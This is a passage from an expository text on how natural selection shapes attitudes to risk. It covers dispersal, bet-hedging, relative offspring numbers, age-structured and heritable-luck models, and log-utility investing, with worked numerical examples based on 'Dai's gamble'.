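Ecologists had studied the same problem by asking why organisms leave a habitat where they could stay. Kuno claimed in *Dispersal and the persistence of populations in unstable habitats* (1981) that dispersing gives an individual more progeny on average when conditions are unpredictable and differ from place to place.

Metz, de Jong and Klinkhamer (1983) corrected him in *What are the advantages of dispersing*. If nothing limits growth, the average number of progeny is the same with and without dispersal. But dispersal raises the geometric mean, so when the two types grow together, the dispersers outgrow those that stay put in the long run. In Dai's gamble, the risky lineage's average size grows by a factor of 500.5 per period whether or not it mixes its two regions, but its typical growth factor is 126 with mixing and 31.6 without.

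Metz and colleagues also found that dispersers can outgrow lineages that stay put even if some die on the way. In the two-region example, a lineage that mixes every period could lose almost three-quarters of its members in transit each time and still outgrow a risky lineage that never moves. It would outgrow a lineage that takes the safe option only if it lost less than about 20 per cent each time.

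Dai doubted that our ancestors faced many correlated risks that they could reduce only by accepting fewer expected descendants. Dispersal partly answers this doubt. A lineage that loses members on every journey has fewer expected descendants than one that stays put, but selection favours it because it grows more steadily. Once the lineage has spread out, however, its members have less reason to avoid other risks, as he argued.

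Few organisms redistribute themselves completely in every generation. Metz and colleagues found that types that disperse only some of their offspring also beat types that disperse none. The best amount of dispersal depends sensitively on the model's details, except that it must be small when there are many independent habitat patches.

Dispersal can even save a population that would die out in each of its habitats alone. Ecologists call a habitat a sink if a population there declines unless newcomers arrive. In a constant environment, once populations reach equilibrium, a parent does best by putting no offspring in sinks. Jansen and Yoshimura (1998), in *Populations can persist in an environment consisting of sink habitats only*, showed that this changes when conditions fluctuate.

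Suppose that each year two habitats independently have an equal chance of multiplying their populations by 0.3 or by 2.5. A population confined to one habitat typically shrinks by about 13 per cent a year, because the geometric mean of those factors is 0.87. If the offspring spread evenly over both habitats every year, the combined population typically grows by about 10 per cent a year.

*Inflationary effects of environmental fluctuations ensure the persistence of sink metapopulations* reports a laboratory test of a related prediction, using the single-celled organism *Paramecium aurelia*. Connected populations, all in sinks, persisted for many generations in a randomly varying environment. As the theory predicted, they persisted only if conditions in different places were weakly correlated and good or bad conditions in one place tended to last. Lasting conditions were unnecessary in the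 two-habitat example because all the offspring spread out every year. When only some individuals move, a run of good years gives a local population time to grow and send out migrants before conditions worsen.

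## A lineage that divides its members between risk and safety

A lineage that spreads over several regions benefits because the gamble is decided separately in each one. Even if a single coin flip decides the result for every risk-taker, a lineage can protect itself by having only some of its members take the risk. If half of them take Dai's gamble, the lineage averages 550 offspring per member in a good period and 50.5 in a bad one. The geometric mean of those numbers is about 167, so this lineage outgrows both one whose members all play safe (100 per period) and one whose members all gamble (31.6).

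To find the best division, let f be the fraction of members who take the risk. A risk-taker leaves 900 more offspring than a safe member in a good period and 99 fewer in a bad one, so the lineage averages 100 + 900f offspring per member in good periods and 100 − 99f in bad ones. As f rises, the log of the good average rises at a rate of 900/(100 + 900f), and the log of the bad average falls at a rate of 99/(100 − 99f). Good and bad periods are equally likely, so the expected log is highest where the two rates are equal, which is when f is 89/198, or about 45 per cent.

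| Members taking the risk | Average in a good period | Average in a bad period | Long-run growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 25% | 325 | 75 | 156 |
| 45% | 505 | 55.5 | 167 |
| 75% | 775 | 26 | 141 |
| 90% | 910 | 11 | 99.6 |
| All | 1,000 | 1 | 31.6 |

The lineage doesn't have to find the exact best fraction, because putting any fraction of its members at risk, up to almost 90 per cent, is better than playing safe throughout. With the best fraction, a lineage that has fifteen good periods out of thirty ends up about five million times as large as the safe one. It needs only nine good periods to be ahead, and the chance of getting at least nine is more than 99 per cent.

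The lineage is now like Kelly's gambler, who bets part of his money and keeps the rest, so Breiman's theorem applies directly. A lineage that sends 45 per cent of its members to the risky option in every period will almost surely outgrow a lineage that uses any other fixed fraction, by a ratio that increases without limit.

Heller and Nehama (2023), in *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion*, give a general condition for dividing a lineage between a safe option and a risky one. A lineage should divide its members whenever the safe option gives more offspring than the risky option's harmonic mean but fewer than its arithmetic mean. The harmonic mean is 1 divided by the average of the reciprocals of the outcomes. For Dai's risky option, the harmonic mean is about 2 and the arithmetic mean is 500.5, so the lineage should divide if the safe option gives between about 2 and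 500.5 offspring.

The arithmetic mean sets the upper limit because a few risk-takers in a cautious lineage hardly change its average in any period. The variation in their offspring numbers therefore does almost no harm, and they help the lineage if they leave more offspring on average than the safe members. The lower limit is so low because a few safe members can greatly help a lineage of gamblers in a bad period, when each gambler leaves one offspring. If the safe option gave only 20 offspring, the best lineage would still have about 48 per cent of its members take it, and would multiply by about 73 per period, more than twice as much as a lineage of gamblers.

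### Log utility in the lineage but not in its members

If each member has log utility over its own offspring, they all choose the safe option. Their lineage grows by 100 per period, while the divided lineage grows about 67 per cent faster.

The winning lineage has the highest expected log of its *average* number of offspring per member, which is about 2.22 at the best fraction. If we instead take the expected log of each member's own offspring and average it over the members, the divided lineage gets only about 1.78, which is worse than the safe lineage's 2. This second calculation penalises a risk-taker's single offspring in a bad period as if the lineage had no other offspring, when the safe members are keeping its numbers up.

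This is Robson's rule for combining shared and independent risk, except that members now differ because they chose differently.

Sinn's theorem still holds for whole lineages, but in his model a member's number of offspring equals the lineage's growth factor, so the difference between members and lineages doesn't show. Hanson's formula also concerns the lineage's growth factor. A planner with log utility over that factor would divide the lineage between risk and safety in the best way if it could, while a risk-neutral planner would make every member gamble. Log utility therefore describes the lineage that wins under shared risk, but it doesn't follow that its members have log utility over their own offspring.

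### Offspring relative to everybody else's

All members of the winning lineage have the same expected relative offspring number, which a simple utility function can describe. An individual's relative offspring number is the number of offspring it leaves divided by the average per individual in the population in the same period. If the divided lineage makes up the whole population, a risk-taker leaves 1,000 offspring in a good period, when the average is 504.5, so its relative number is 1.98. In a bad period it leaves 1 when the average is 55.5, which gives 0.02, so its expected relative number is 1. A safe member has a relative number of 0.20 in a good period and 1.80 in a bad one, so its expected relative number is also 1.

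This equality follows from the condition for the best fraction. In a good period, an extra risk-taker raises the log of the lineage's average at the rate 900/(100 + 900f), which is also the amount by which a risk-taker's relative number exceeds a safe member's. In a bad period, an extra risk-taker lowers the log at a rate equal to the amount by which a risk-taker's relative number falls short of a safe member's. At the best fraction the two rates are equal, so risk-takers and safe members have the same expected relative number. That number must be 1, because relative numbers always average 1 over the whole population.

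With any other fraction, one option gives a higher expected relative number than the other.

| Members taking the risk | Risk-taker's expected relative number | Safe member's expected relative number |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 (for a lone risk-taker) | 1 |
| 25% | 1.55 | 0.82 |
| 45% | 1 | 1 |
| 75% | 0.66 | 2.01 |
| All | 1 | 50 (for a lone safe member) |

The biologist Alan Grafen generalised from such cases in *Formal Darwinism, the individual-as-maximizing-agent analogy and bet-hedging* (1999). He concluded that the strategy with the highest geometric mean of absolute offspring numbers also has the highest arithmetic mean of relative numbers, measured against a population that already follows that strategy. He built on a 1995 model by John McNamara, in which the environment varies from year to year and organisms must act before they know what kind of year it will be.

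Grafen uses relative numbers because an offspring matters more to the future population when there are few others. One offspring in a population of ten is a larger share than a thousand offspring in a population of a million. In Dai's gamble, a risk-taker's thousand offspring arrive in the same period as everybody else's thousands, so each counts for less. A safe member's hundred offspring count most in a bad period, when they have little competition.

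The winning individual can therefore be risk-neutral, as Shulman's account requires, if it counts relative numbers. When each individual's luck is independent and the population is large, the average hardly changes from one period to the next. Relative numbers are then proportional to absolute ones, so the same rule makes everyone gamble. Risk neutrality about relative numbers thus gives the right choice whether risk is independent or shared, whereas risk neutrality about absolute numbers fails when risk is shared.

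Economists reached a similar conclusion by asking what individuals would have to care about. *Decision making under uncertainty and the evolution of interdependent preferences* (Curry, 2001) concludes that they would have to care about other individuals' results as well as their own. These preferences are interdependent because the same number of offspring is worth less to an individual when others have more. The geneticist H. Allen Orr also connected relative numbers with utility in a 2007 paper.

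However, a high expected relative number alone does not show that a lineage will spread. In a population where everyone else plays safe, a risk-taker's relative number is either 10 or 0.01, with an average of about 5. Yet a lineage of pure risk-takers would typically shrink by a factor of about three per period compared with the rest of the population. The average of 5 implies only that a lineage would outgrow the population if some *small* fraction of its members took the risk.

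McNamara's result therefore assumes that mutations can produce every mixture of the available strategies. Grafen admits that this assumption is untrue but thinks it is often reasonable. Where mixtures can't arise, the safe lineage beats the gamblers, and its members do not maximise their expected relative numbers.

### Keeping the mixture from one period to the next

It is harder to see how a lineage could keep 45 per cent of its members taking the risk. If risk-takers had only risk-taking offspring, and safe members only safe ones, the risk-takers' share would rise to about 89 per cent after one good period or fall below 1 per cent after one bad one. The two groups would in effect be separate lineages, and the safe one would eventually outgrow the other.

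In 1982 William Cooper and R. H. Kaplan proposed that organisms solve this problem by leaving each member's development to chance. Every member inherits the same probability of developing one way rather than the other, and something unpredictable in its development or surroundings determines the outcome. The proportions then return to roughly the same values in each generation, whatever happened in the last one. If the inherited probability moves away from the best value, selection tends to bring it back.

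*How Portfolio Theory Parallels Evolutionary Biology and Predicts Design by Coin-flipping* (Cooper, 2013) explains the idea with rabbits that must grow a winter coat before they can tell whether it will snow. White rabbits triple their numbers in snowy winters and only replace themselves in snowless ones, and the reverse is true of dark rabbits. Over five winters of each kind, an all-white or all-dark population grows 243-fold. A population that is half white and half dark at the start of every winter doubles each year and grows 1,024-fold.

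Mixing can also help when one coat is worse than the other. If dark rabbits only double in their good winters, an all-dark population grows 32-fold over the same ten years. A population that is one-quarter dark grows 298-fold, more than an all-white population does.

Cooper calls this "coin-flipping altruism". In his view, the dark rabbits have lost a forced gamble and accept worse prospects for the good of the population. They average 1.5 offspring, while white rabbits average 2. In Dai's gamble, the altruists would be the cautious 55 per cent, since they leave 100 offspring each while the risk-takers average 500.5.

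Grafen disagrees, because both types do equally well in relative numbers. With three-quarters of the rabbits white, the population multiplies by 2.5 in a snowy winter and by 1.25 in a snowless one. A white rabbit's relative number is therefore 1.2 or 0.8, and a dark rabbit's is 0.4 or 1.6. Both average 1. Cooper is right about the absolute numbers, but a dark rabbit has the same expected share of the next generation as a white one. Switching coats would not increase that share, so the dark rabbit isn't sacrificing anything that selection would otherwise reward.

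Grafen also objects to explaining individual choices by bet-hedging, the biologists' term for giving up some average reproductive success to reduce its variation between generations. The term fits the divided lineage in Dai's gamble. That lineage has a lower expected growth factor than one that always gambles (280 against 500.5), but its results vary much less. Grafen accepts bet-hedging as a description of a lineage but denies that individuals benefit from steadier offspring numbers of their own.

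In his example, wet and dry years are equally likely, and each mother divides her effort between young that survive only wet years and young that survive only dry ones. If she divides it equally, half her young survive every year. Suppose instead that each mother tosses a coin to decide which kind gets 80 per cent of her effort. Her own number of survivors becomes much less predictable, but in a large population about half the mothers favour each kind, so their lineage grows as fast as before. Its growth depends on how the young of the whole lineage are divided between the two kinds, whether each mother produces both, as a desert plant does when only some of its seeds germinate, or the mothers specialise at random.

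### Members with different attitudes to risk

A creature that chooses between two options by tossing a coin weighted 45 to 55 behaves as if it preferred the toss to either option. Expected utility theory rules out this preference, because the value of the toss is a weighted average of the two options' values and can't exceed the better one. Heller and Nehama show that a lineage can get the same result without randomising if its members have different, fixed attitudes to shared risk.

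In their model, all members of a generation face the same choice between a safe option and a risky one, but the options change between generations, and so does the best fraction of risk-takers. Almost everybody should gamble if the safe option is barely better than the risky option's harmonic mean, and almost nobody should if it is close to the arithmetic mean. Members will divide correctly in every case if their attitudes to risk vary suitably. The boldest must be risk-neutral, and the most cautious must value a gamble at its harmonic mean, as an agent with γ = −1 does. For Dai's risky option, the sure amount that members consider equally good would range from about 2 to 500.5, and 45 per cent of members would value the option above 100.

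If the risky option has two equally likely outcomes, the member in the middle of this range values it at its geometric mean, as an agent with log utility would. Log utility is then the typical attitude in the winning population, but only because other members are bolder or more cautious. For gambles with other odds, the middle member's choices don't fit any expected utility function.

The exact range of attitudes is complicated, so Heller and Nehama tested simpler ones by simulation. They generated 10.7 million choices between a safe option and a two-outcome gamble, with random odds and payoffs, and compared each population's long-run growth factor with the best possible one.

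| Attitude to shared risk | Growth factor lost per generation |
|---|---|
| All risk-neutral | 7.7% |
| All with γ = −1 | 7.6% |
| All with log utility | 2.1% |
| Power utility, γ spread evenly from 1 to −1 | 0.14% |

Log utility is the best attitude to risk if all members of a lineage must share one, but a simple spread of attitudes does much better. In Dai's gamble, that spread would lead about 40 per cent of members to take the risk, and their lineage would grow at within half a per cent of the best rate. A lineage whose members all had log utility would lose about 40 per cent per period. This loss is far greater than in the simulations because Dai's payoffs are so extreme.

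Heller and Nehama suggest that evolution might stop at such a simple spread, because a further gain of 0.14 per cent might not justify the extra brainpower needed for more complicated preferences, but they don't formally model that burden. Their mechanism doesn't work if each offspring copies its parent's attitude, for the same reason that separate groups of white and dark rabbits don't keep their proportions. All members must carry the same genes, and those genes must produce different attitudes in different individuals. Alternatively, each member could draw an attitude at random for each decision, but then individuals would be randomising their choices again, as with the coin.

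Heller and Nehama's model predicts relative risk aversion between 0 and 2. As evidence, they cite a study of life insurance data by Halek and Eisenhauer, in which about 80 per cent of people fell within that range. But those people were making decisions about money, and the risk of dying early is mostly separate for each person. The model makes everybody risk-neutral about separate risks to offspring. The caution observed in the study could just as well reflect diminishing returns to money, so the match gives their account little support.

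### Strategies and utility functions

The philosopher Samir Okasha examined the consequences for expected utility theory in *Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk* (2011). He argued that log utility over an individual's own offspring leads to the choices that selection favours only when risk is purely shared, a restriction he says Sinn did not mention. The divided lineage shows that his claim holds only when all members of a lineage must choose alike. The risk in Dai's gamble is purely shared, but individuals with log utility over their own offspring still choose wrongly if other lineages can divide their members between risk and safety.

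When shared and separate risks are combined, selection can favour a gamble that looks worse to the individual. For example, it favoured Dai's risky option, in which each individual's luck is separate, over a gamble between 100 and 1,100 offspring in which everyone shares the same outcome. Robson concluded that evolution may therefore produce individuals whose choices violate expected utility, while Curry argued that expected utility still holds.

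Okasha finds no contradiction, because Robson counts an individual's own offspring while Curry counts relative numbers, and a utility function over relative numbers does give the right choices. We can check this by letting a lineage divide its members between those two gambles. The lineage grows fastest with about 21 per cent of its members in the shared gamble, which raises its growth factor from 500.5 to about 511. With that split, the expected relative number is 1 for both gambles, because the shared gamble yields 1,100 offspring only when the lineage's average is 625, and 100 when the average is 417. An individual's better odds in the shared gamble give it no advantage, because its good luck always coincides with other members' good luck.

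A creature could also make the right choices by counting absolute offspring and distorting the probabilities. In McNamara's model, selection favours whatever maximises expected offspring when each kind of year is weighted in a particular way. The weight is the year's probability divided by the population's average success in that kind of year, scaled so that the weights add up to 1. In Dai's gamble, when the best fraction of the lineage takes the risk, a bad period gets a weight of 90 per cent instead of 50. The risky option is then worth 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 1, or about 100, the same as the safe one.

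Okasha points out that this formula resembles several rivals of expected utility theory, in which people weight outcomes by something other than their probabilities. Economists developed these theories partly because people violate the independence axiom, which requires that a preference between two options shouldn't change when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third. Experiments by John Kagel, Raymond Battalio and Leonard Green found broadly similar violations in rats, and Okasha takes this as a sign of a common evolutionary origin.

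The resemblance may be superficial. McNamara's weights depend on how many others take the same risk. The weight on a bad period would be 50 per cent if everybody in the population played safe, or if each risk-taker's luck were independent. Varying only an individual's own odds and prizes in an experiment would not change these weights, so violations in such an experiment don't show that shared risk caused them. Okasha himself leaves open whether evolution can explain the violations that economists have found.

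These results also bear on Dai's conclusion that evolution selects strategies rather than utility functions. He supported it with a variant of his gamble in which creatures share one risk in odd-numbered periods and face separate risks in even-numbered ones. A creature would then need log utility in odd periods and linear utility in even ones, and he thought a function that changed with the correlation of each risk hardly counted as a utility function.

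Curry's approach answers that objection. A creature that is risk-neutral about relative numbers has the same utility function in every period, and its behaviour changes only because shared luck moves the average while separate luck leaves it steady. But Dai's conclusion is still correct in an important respect, because once 45 per cent of the population takes the risk, both options are worth the same to every individual and the utility function no longer determines which one it chooses. The choice must then come from an inherited 45 per cent probability of taking the risk, or from some equivalent variety among the members.

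Using relative numbers also takes information that most organisms lack. An individual would have to know how many offspring others will have in each kind of period, which depends on what those others choose. Okasha thinks most organisms probably can't keep track of this, and Heller and Nehama make a similar objection to McNamara's solution. A rabbit that turns white with a fixed probability doesn't need this information, because selection can adjust the probability over many generations. Evolution might therefore produce creatures that value food, sex or their own young, along with inherited habits that make the lineage divide in roughly the right way.

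Hanson replied to Dai that preferences can treat the shared and separate parts of a risk differently. Robson and Robalino likewise expect ordinary expected utility to apply to separate gambles, but think preferences may be interdependent for correlated ones. Even with this distinction, a creature can't value the shared part by looking only at its own outcomes. Dai's gamble, for example, is entirely shared, and taking the risk is good when few others take it and bad when most do.

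## Luck that lasts or is inherited

Robson's contrast between shared and separate risk came from models in which each generation reproduces once and is then no longer counted. In *On the biological foundation of risk preferences*, Robatto and Szentes (2017) instead used continuous time, where offspring can arrive at any moment and occasional environmental changes alter the whole population's birth and death rates at once. They found that selection then penalises shared variation in these rates no more than separate variation, provided that age doesn't affect fertility or mortality.

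### Offspring that arrive continuously

*Evolved Attitudes to Idiosyncratic and Aggregate Risk in Age-Structured Populations* (Robson and Samuelson, 2019) gives a short derivation of this result. Suppose the birth rate minus the death rate is λ₁ in one state of the environment and λ₂ in the other.

1. While the first state lasts, the lineage grows at rate λ₁, so a spell of length t multiplies its size by e^(λ₁t).
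2. Growth in successive spells multiplies, so the exponents add. After spending a total time of t₁ in the first state and t₂ in the second, the lineage has multiplied by e^(λ₁t₁ + λ₂t₂).
3. The average growth rate is the exponent divided by the total time T, or λ₁t₁/T + λ₂t₂/T.
4. Over a long history, the fraction of time in each state settles at that state's long-run probability. Long-run growth is therefore p₁λ₁ + p₂λ₂, the ordinary average of the rates.

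If nobody dies, a lineage whose members all share a birth rate that is 0 half the time and 2 the other half grows at a long-run rate of 1. So does a lineage with a constant birth rate of 1, and so does a large lineage in which each newborn independently draws a rate of 0 or 2 with equal probability.

Changing the timing of births can reverse the result of Dai's gamble. In the original, a parent has all its young at the end of the period and then drops out of the population. In a variant, Dai's numbers are births per century, the young arrive at a steady rate and start breeding at once, and parents survive. The safe option then gives one birth a year, and the risky one gives either 0.01 or 10. The risky rate averages about 5, so the gambling lineage outgrows the safe one even though everyone has the same luck. A good century now multiplies the gambling lineage by e^1,000 instead of 1,000,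 because offspring that arrive early have offspring of their own.

### Growth rates and growth factors

This is consistent with Sinn's theorem, because the average growth rate is the expected log of the lineage's growth factor. Robson and Samuelson attribute the apparent conflict to the models comparing a gamble with different riskless alternatives.

If the rates are again 0 and 2, and each draw lasts one unit of time, the lineage multiplies by either 1 or e² (about 7.39) in each draw. The average *rate* is 1, and steady growth at that rate multiplies a lineage by 2.72 per unit of time. The average *factor* is 4.19. A lineage that faces the shared gamble typically multiplies by 2.72 per unit of time, so it does as well as one that grows steadily at the average rate, but much worse than one that grows steadily by the average factor.

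Log utility over a lineage's growth factor is the same attitude as risk neutrality over its growth rate, so describing Dai's original gamble in rates doesn't change which option wins. Growth factors of 1 and 1,000 correspond to rates of 0 and 6.91, which average 3.45, while the safe factor of 100 corresponds to a rate of 4.61.

What an individual should care about depends on which of these quantities its choices affect. If food determines an animal's birth rate and its young breed at once, selection produces the same attitude to shared and separate risks over food. If food determines the size of a single batch of young, selection produces more caution about shared risks than about separate ones. Robson and Samuelson measure this caution by absolute risk aversion, −u″(c)/u′(c), where u(c) is the expected number of offspring from an amount c of food. This measure is higher for shared risks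 by u′(c)/u(c), the proportional gain in offspring from a little more food.

Robatto and Szentes found that evolution favours less tolerance for the risk of natural disasters, which cut the population instantly. Such a shared loss slows growth more than separate deaths with the same probability, as in the earlier example of a catastrophe that kills 97 per cent of a population. A lineage could therefore be risk-neutral about good and bad seasons but still gain from avoiding places that flood.

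The assumption that age makes no difference is roughly right for microbes that can divide again soon after they form, but not for most animals, whose newborns have to grow up before they can reproduce.

### A delay before the first birth

Robson and Samuelson allowed fertility and mortality to vary with age, and they assumed that the environment changes rarely. The mix of ages then has time to settle in each state, and long-run growth is close to the average of the growth rates that the population would have if each state lasted forever. The Euler–Lotka equation gives the growth rate λ for a single state:

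1 = ∫ e^(−λa) p_a μ_a da

Here p_a is the probability of surviving to age a, and μ_a is the birth rate at that age. The factor e^(−λa) discounts later births because the population grows before they occur. The growth rate λ is the value at which a newborn's expected future births, discounted this way, add up to one.

Whether shared risk helps or harms a lineage depends on how λ responds to fertility. If λ rises linearly with fertility, good and bad spells cancel out. If the rise flattens at higher fertility, a lineage that alternates between high and low fertility grows more slowly than one whose fertility stays at the average.

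With no deaths and no delay before reproduction, the growth rate λ equals the birth rate μ, and selection is neutral towards shared risk. If members start reproducing at age M and then continue at a constant rate, the equation becomes μ = λe^(λM). Doubling the birth rate then increases the growth rate by less than double, because delayed births contribute less to growth when the population is growing faster. Selection therefore favours caution about shared risks to fertility.

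Robson and Samuelson estimate the strength of this caution from figures for poorer modern societies. Between the ages of 15 and 45, a woman in these societies has about six children, three of them daughters, or 0.1 daughters a year. For simplicity, they assume that fertility continues after 45. Relative risk aversion over the birth rate is then 0.66, where 0 is risk neutrality and 1 is log utility.

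In this example, steady fertility of 0.1 gives growth of about 4.8 per cent a year before subtracting deaths. If everyone's fertility instead alternated between long spells at 0.05 and equally long spells at 0.15, growth would average about 4.6 per cent, the same as with steady fertility of 0.091. This loss is much smaller than in models where each generation reproduces once.

Utility is again exactly logarithmic if everyone reproduces at a single age. Suppose that each newborn leaves an average of R offspring, all at age M. The equation reduces to 1 = Re^(−λM), so λ = (ln R)/M. Averaging λ over the states of the environment then means averaging the log of R, as in Dai's original gamble. This life history fits insects that have one generation a year and die after laying eggs. Hanson predicted in 1997 that agents would be as cautious about shared risks as log utility implies. That is probably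 too much caution for species that breed repeatedly over many years, such as humans, if the risks affect fertility at every adult age.

### Shocks that affect only some ages

A shared risk can even speed up growth if it affects the fertility of the young. Suppose that everyone has one offspring per unit of time, nobody dies, and each newborn also has an average of ε extra offspring almost at once. The extra offspring do the same, so the lineage grows at a rate of 1/(1 − ε). If ε alternates between long, equal spells at 0 and ½, the growth rate alternates between 1 and 2 and averages 1.5. If ε stays at its average of ¼, the growth rate is only 1.33.

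The risk helps because the population contains more young members when it grows faster, so extra fertility benefits more parents if it comes among the young, and relatively few if it comes among the old. If the same extra offspring came at age 2, fluctuations would lower average growth from 1.0327 to 1.0317.

Robson and Samuelson prove that small, rare shocks to fertility speed up growth below a certain age and slow it above that age. When fertility and mortality are the same at every age, this threshold is the average age of the population. Assuming that extra income raises fertility in direct proportion and leaves mortality unchanged, they predict that younger adults will seek shared risks to income while older ones avoid them. This might help explain why people move out of the stock market later in life.

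However, the prediction is sensitive to when fertility stops. If fertility is 0.1 daughters a year and stops at 45, the formula puts the dividing age at about 15, which is also when fertility starts. Almost every adult should then be averse to shared risk. If fertility never stopped, the dividing age would be about 24.

The evidence they cite is also mixed. Dohmen and colleagues found that people become less willing to take risks as they age, but did not examine stock holdings separately. Ameriks and Zeldes did not find that people gradually reduce the share of their savings in stocks as they age, although some older people sell all their stocks at once.

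Whether variation in mortality speeds up growth again depends on the riskless alternative. In Robson and Samuelson's simple model, animals can reproduce at age 1 and, if they survive, again at age 2. Suppose each animal has one offspring at each age, and its chance of surviving from age 1 to age 2 alternates between long, equal spells at 90 per cent and 10 per cent. Its lineage typically multiplies by 1.31 per period. With a steady survival chance of 50 per cent, it would multiply by 1.37, so the variation appears harmful. But averaging the death rates instead of the survival chances gives a steady survival chance of only 30 per cent, and the lineage would then multiply by 1.24. Robson and Samuelson's conclusion that small, rare shocks to mortality at any age speed up growth applies to shocks to death rates, and can reverse for shocks to survival chances.

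Robatto and Szentes argued in an online appendix that shared risk remains neutral for any age structure. Robson and Samuelson replied that the two sides agree on the formula for growth but compare the gamble with different averages. In the example with extra offspring at birth, members average one offspring each in lean spells and two in good ones. The overall average of 1.5 matches the growth rate, so the risk is neutral by that comparison. But the 1.5 already includes the effect of having more newborns in good spells. An individual's choice affects its own fertility at each age, not the age mix of the population, so Robson and Samuelson's comparison seems more useful for explaining individual attitudes.

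Caution about shared risk can also be much stronger than log utility implies. In *The evolution of risk attitudes with fertility thresholds*, Robson and Samuelson (2022) considered populations of mixed ages in which small amounts of consumption add little to fertility or, in the simplest case, nobody reproduces below a certain level of consumption. They found that selection can make such populations arbitrarily averse to shared risks. Log utility therefore has a special status only when everyone reproduces at the same age.

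### Children who inherit their parent's luck

In the models so far, parents don't pass separate luck on to their children, who draw their own. Heller and Robson (2021), in *Evolution, heritable risk, and skewness loving*, considered luck that children inherit. In their model, where age again makes no difference, a newborn takes on its parent's current birth rate and keeps it until it draws a new one.

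Suppose that a member's birth rate is either 0 or 2, with equal probability at each draw, that members redraw once per unit of time on average, and that nobody dies. We can find the long-run growth rate g in four steps.

1. Let p be the fraction of members with the high rate. They have two offspring each per unit of time and the others have none, so g = 2p.
2. The high-rate group gains two members per head from births, because its children inherit the high rate. It loses one per head from redraws.
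3. The whole population redraws at rate 1, and half of the draws are high. This adds ½ member for each member of the population, or 1/(2p) for each member of the high-rate group. The group therefore grows at a rate of 1 + 1/(2p).
4. Once p has settled, the group and the population must grow equally fast. Since 2p = g, this means that g = 1 + 1/g, and the positive solution is about 1.62.

The average draw is 1, and growth would also be 1 if everyone shared the same luck or if each newborn drew its own. Inheritance raises growth to 1.62 because lucky parents have more children, who are lucky too. About 81 per cent of the population has the high rate at any time, although only half of the draws are high.

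| Average time between redraws | Members with the high rate | Long-run growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 1.10 |
| 1 | 81% | 1.62 |
| 10 | 98% | 1.95 |

Heller and Robson prove that long-run growth always exceeds both the average rate drawn and the highest possible rate minus the redraw rate. If luck lasts long enough, growth therefore approaches the highest rate, however unlikely that rate is at each draw. Widening the spread of possible rates without changing their average also increases growth, so selection favours taking risks with the birth rate.

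This advantage comes from averaging over families whose members share their luck. If everyone redrew simultaneously once per unit of time, half the families would multiply by 1 between redraws and half by 7.39. The whole lineage would multiply by the average, 4.19, which is a growth rate of 1.43. Random intervals raise this rate to 1.62 because some families keep the high rate for much longer than one unit.

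Heller and Robson think such luck was common among our ancestors. Children in a hunter-gatherer society might copy a parent's way of finding food, for example, and do well as long as it worked. Their model also suits animals that breed where they were born. Heller and Robson describe a related 2011 model by McNamara and Dall, in which breeding sites tend to stay good or bad from year to year. If animals can't judge a site well, they do best by staying at their birthplace, because more animals are born at good sites. A single lucky catch doesn't fit Heller and Robson's model unless its benefits reach the next generation.

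### Families that succeed or fail together

All the members of a family might also lose their luck together, for example when a food source they all rely on disappears. Heller and Robson show that this doesn't change the growth rate if there are infinitely many families. The population can keep growing even if every family eventually dies out. If each family has an even chance of quadrupling or dying out in each period, half of the remaining families disappear every time, but the total population doubles.

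With a finite number of families, that population would eventually die out. Heller and Robson simulated a less extreme case, with 3,000 agents in 300 families. Birth rates were 0 or 2 per cent a year, and the death rate was 1.4 per cent. In theory, the total population of an infinite number of such families would grow by 0.014 per cent a year, but a single isolated family would shrink by 0.4 per cent a year.

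The outcome depended on how often agents moved to another family and took on its luck. When they rarely moved, a few successful families came to hold most of the population, so most agents in effect shared the same luck, and populations tended to die out. When they moved about as often as families redrew their luck, no family in the run that Heller and Robson illustrate held more than about 2 per cent of the population, and growth stayed close to the prediction. Movement between families therefore has the same effect as mixing between regions in Dai's gamble.

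### A liking for large prizes

Heller and Robson link inherited luck to people's liking for skewed gambles, which offer a small chance of a very large gain. They assume that the birth rate rises with consumption, but by less and less, which by itself favours caution. Suppose that the birth rate is the square root of consumption and that each member of the population redraws its consumption at rate 1. An even chance of consuming 0 or 0.25 units then gives a growth rate of 0.31, less than the 0.35 from consuming the average for certain. But a 1 per cent chance of 25 units and a 99 per cent chance of nothing gives a growth rate of about 4.0, compared with 0.5 from consuming the average for certain.

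They suggest that selection therefore made people generally cautious but willing to buy lottery tickets, and they cite studies of lottery players and racetrack bettors who seem to prefer skewed bets. The result doesn't depend on skewness, though. An even chance of 0 or 25 units, which isn't skewed, leads to growth of 4.5, compared with 3.5 from its average. The size of the best outcome relative to the redraw rate also matters, so the model predicts a liking for large, lasting prizes even when they are not rare. People's taste for long shots fits the model but doesn't distinguish it from other explanations.

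When luck is inherited, an individual that applies log utility to its own birth rate can also choose badly. It would prefer any certain rate above zero to a gamble between rates of 0 and 2, but its lineage would fall behind one that gambled unless the certain rate was at least 1.62.

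## Investors who reinvest in a securities market

When people reinvest what they earn, their money multiplies from one period to the next, as a lineage does. Economists have therefore used the idea of natural selection to ask which investors will end up owning a market. In the early 1950s, Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman used a similar comparison to argue that competition favours firms that behave as if they maximised profits. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, call the general idea the market selection hypothesis. Most research on it concerns whether investors with accurate beliefs win. But Blume and Easley's 1992 paper also singled out log utility, and Hanson cited it in 1997 for that result.

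### Two securities at given prices

Suppose good and bad periods are equally likely, as in Dai's gamble, and a market offers one security for each. The first returns about 1,009 times the amount invested if the period is good, the second returns 111 times the amount invested if the period is bad, and each returns nothing otherwise. Economists call these Arrow securities, after Kenneth Arrow.

An investor can build both of Dai's options from the two securities. Putting 9.9 per cent of wealth into the good-period security and the rest into the other returns 100 in either kind of period. Putting 99.1 per cent into the good-period security and the rest into the other returns 1,000 in a good period and 1 in a bad one.

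If a log-utility investor puts a fraction a of its wealth into the good-period security, its expected log growth is ½ log(1,009a) + ½ log(111(1 − a)). The two prices only add a constant to this expression, so they don't affect the best choice, which is a = ½. The investor's wealth then multiplies by 504.5 in a good period and 55.5 in a bad one, as does the lineage that sends 45 per cent of its members to Dai's risky option. With other odds, the investor would still put into each security a fraction of its wealth equal to the probability that the security pays out.

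The investors in this table all know the true odds and reinvest everything.

| Investor | Share in good-period security | Growth factor, good period | Growth factor, bad period | Long-run growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 100% | 1,009 | 0 | 0 |
| γ = ½ | 90% | 909 | 11 | 100 |
| Log utility | 50% | 504.5 | 55.5 | 167 |
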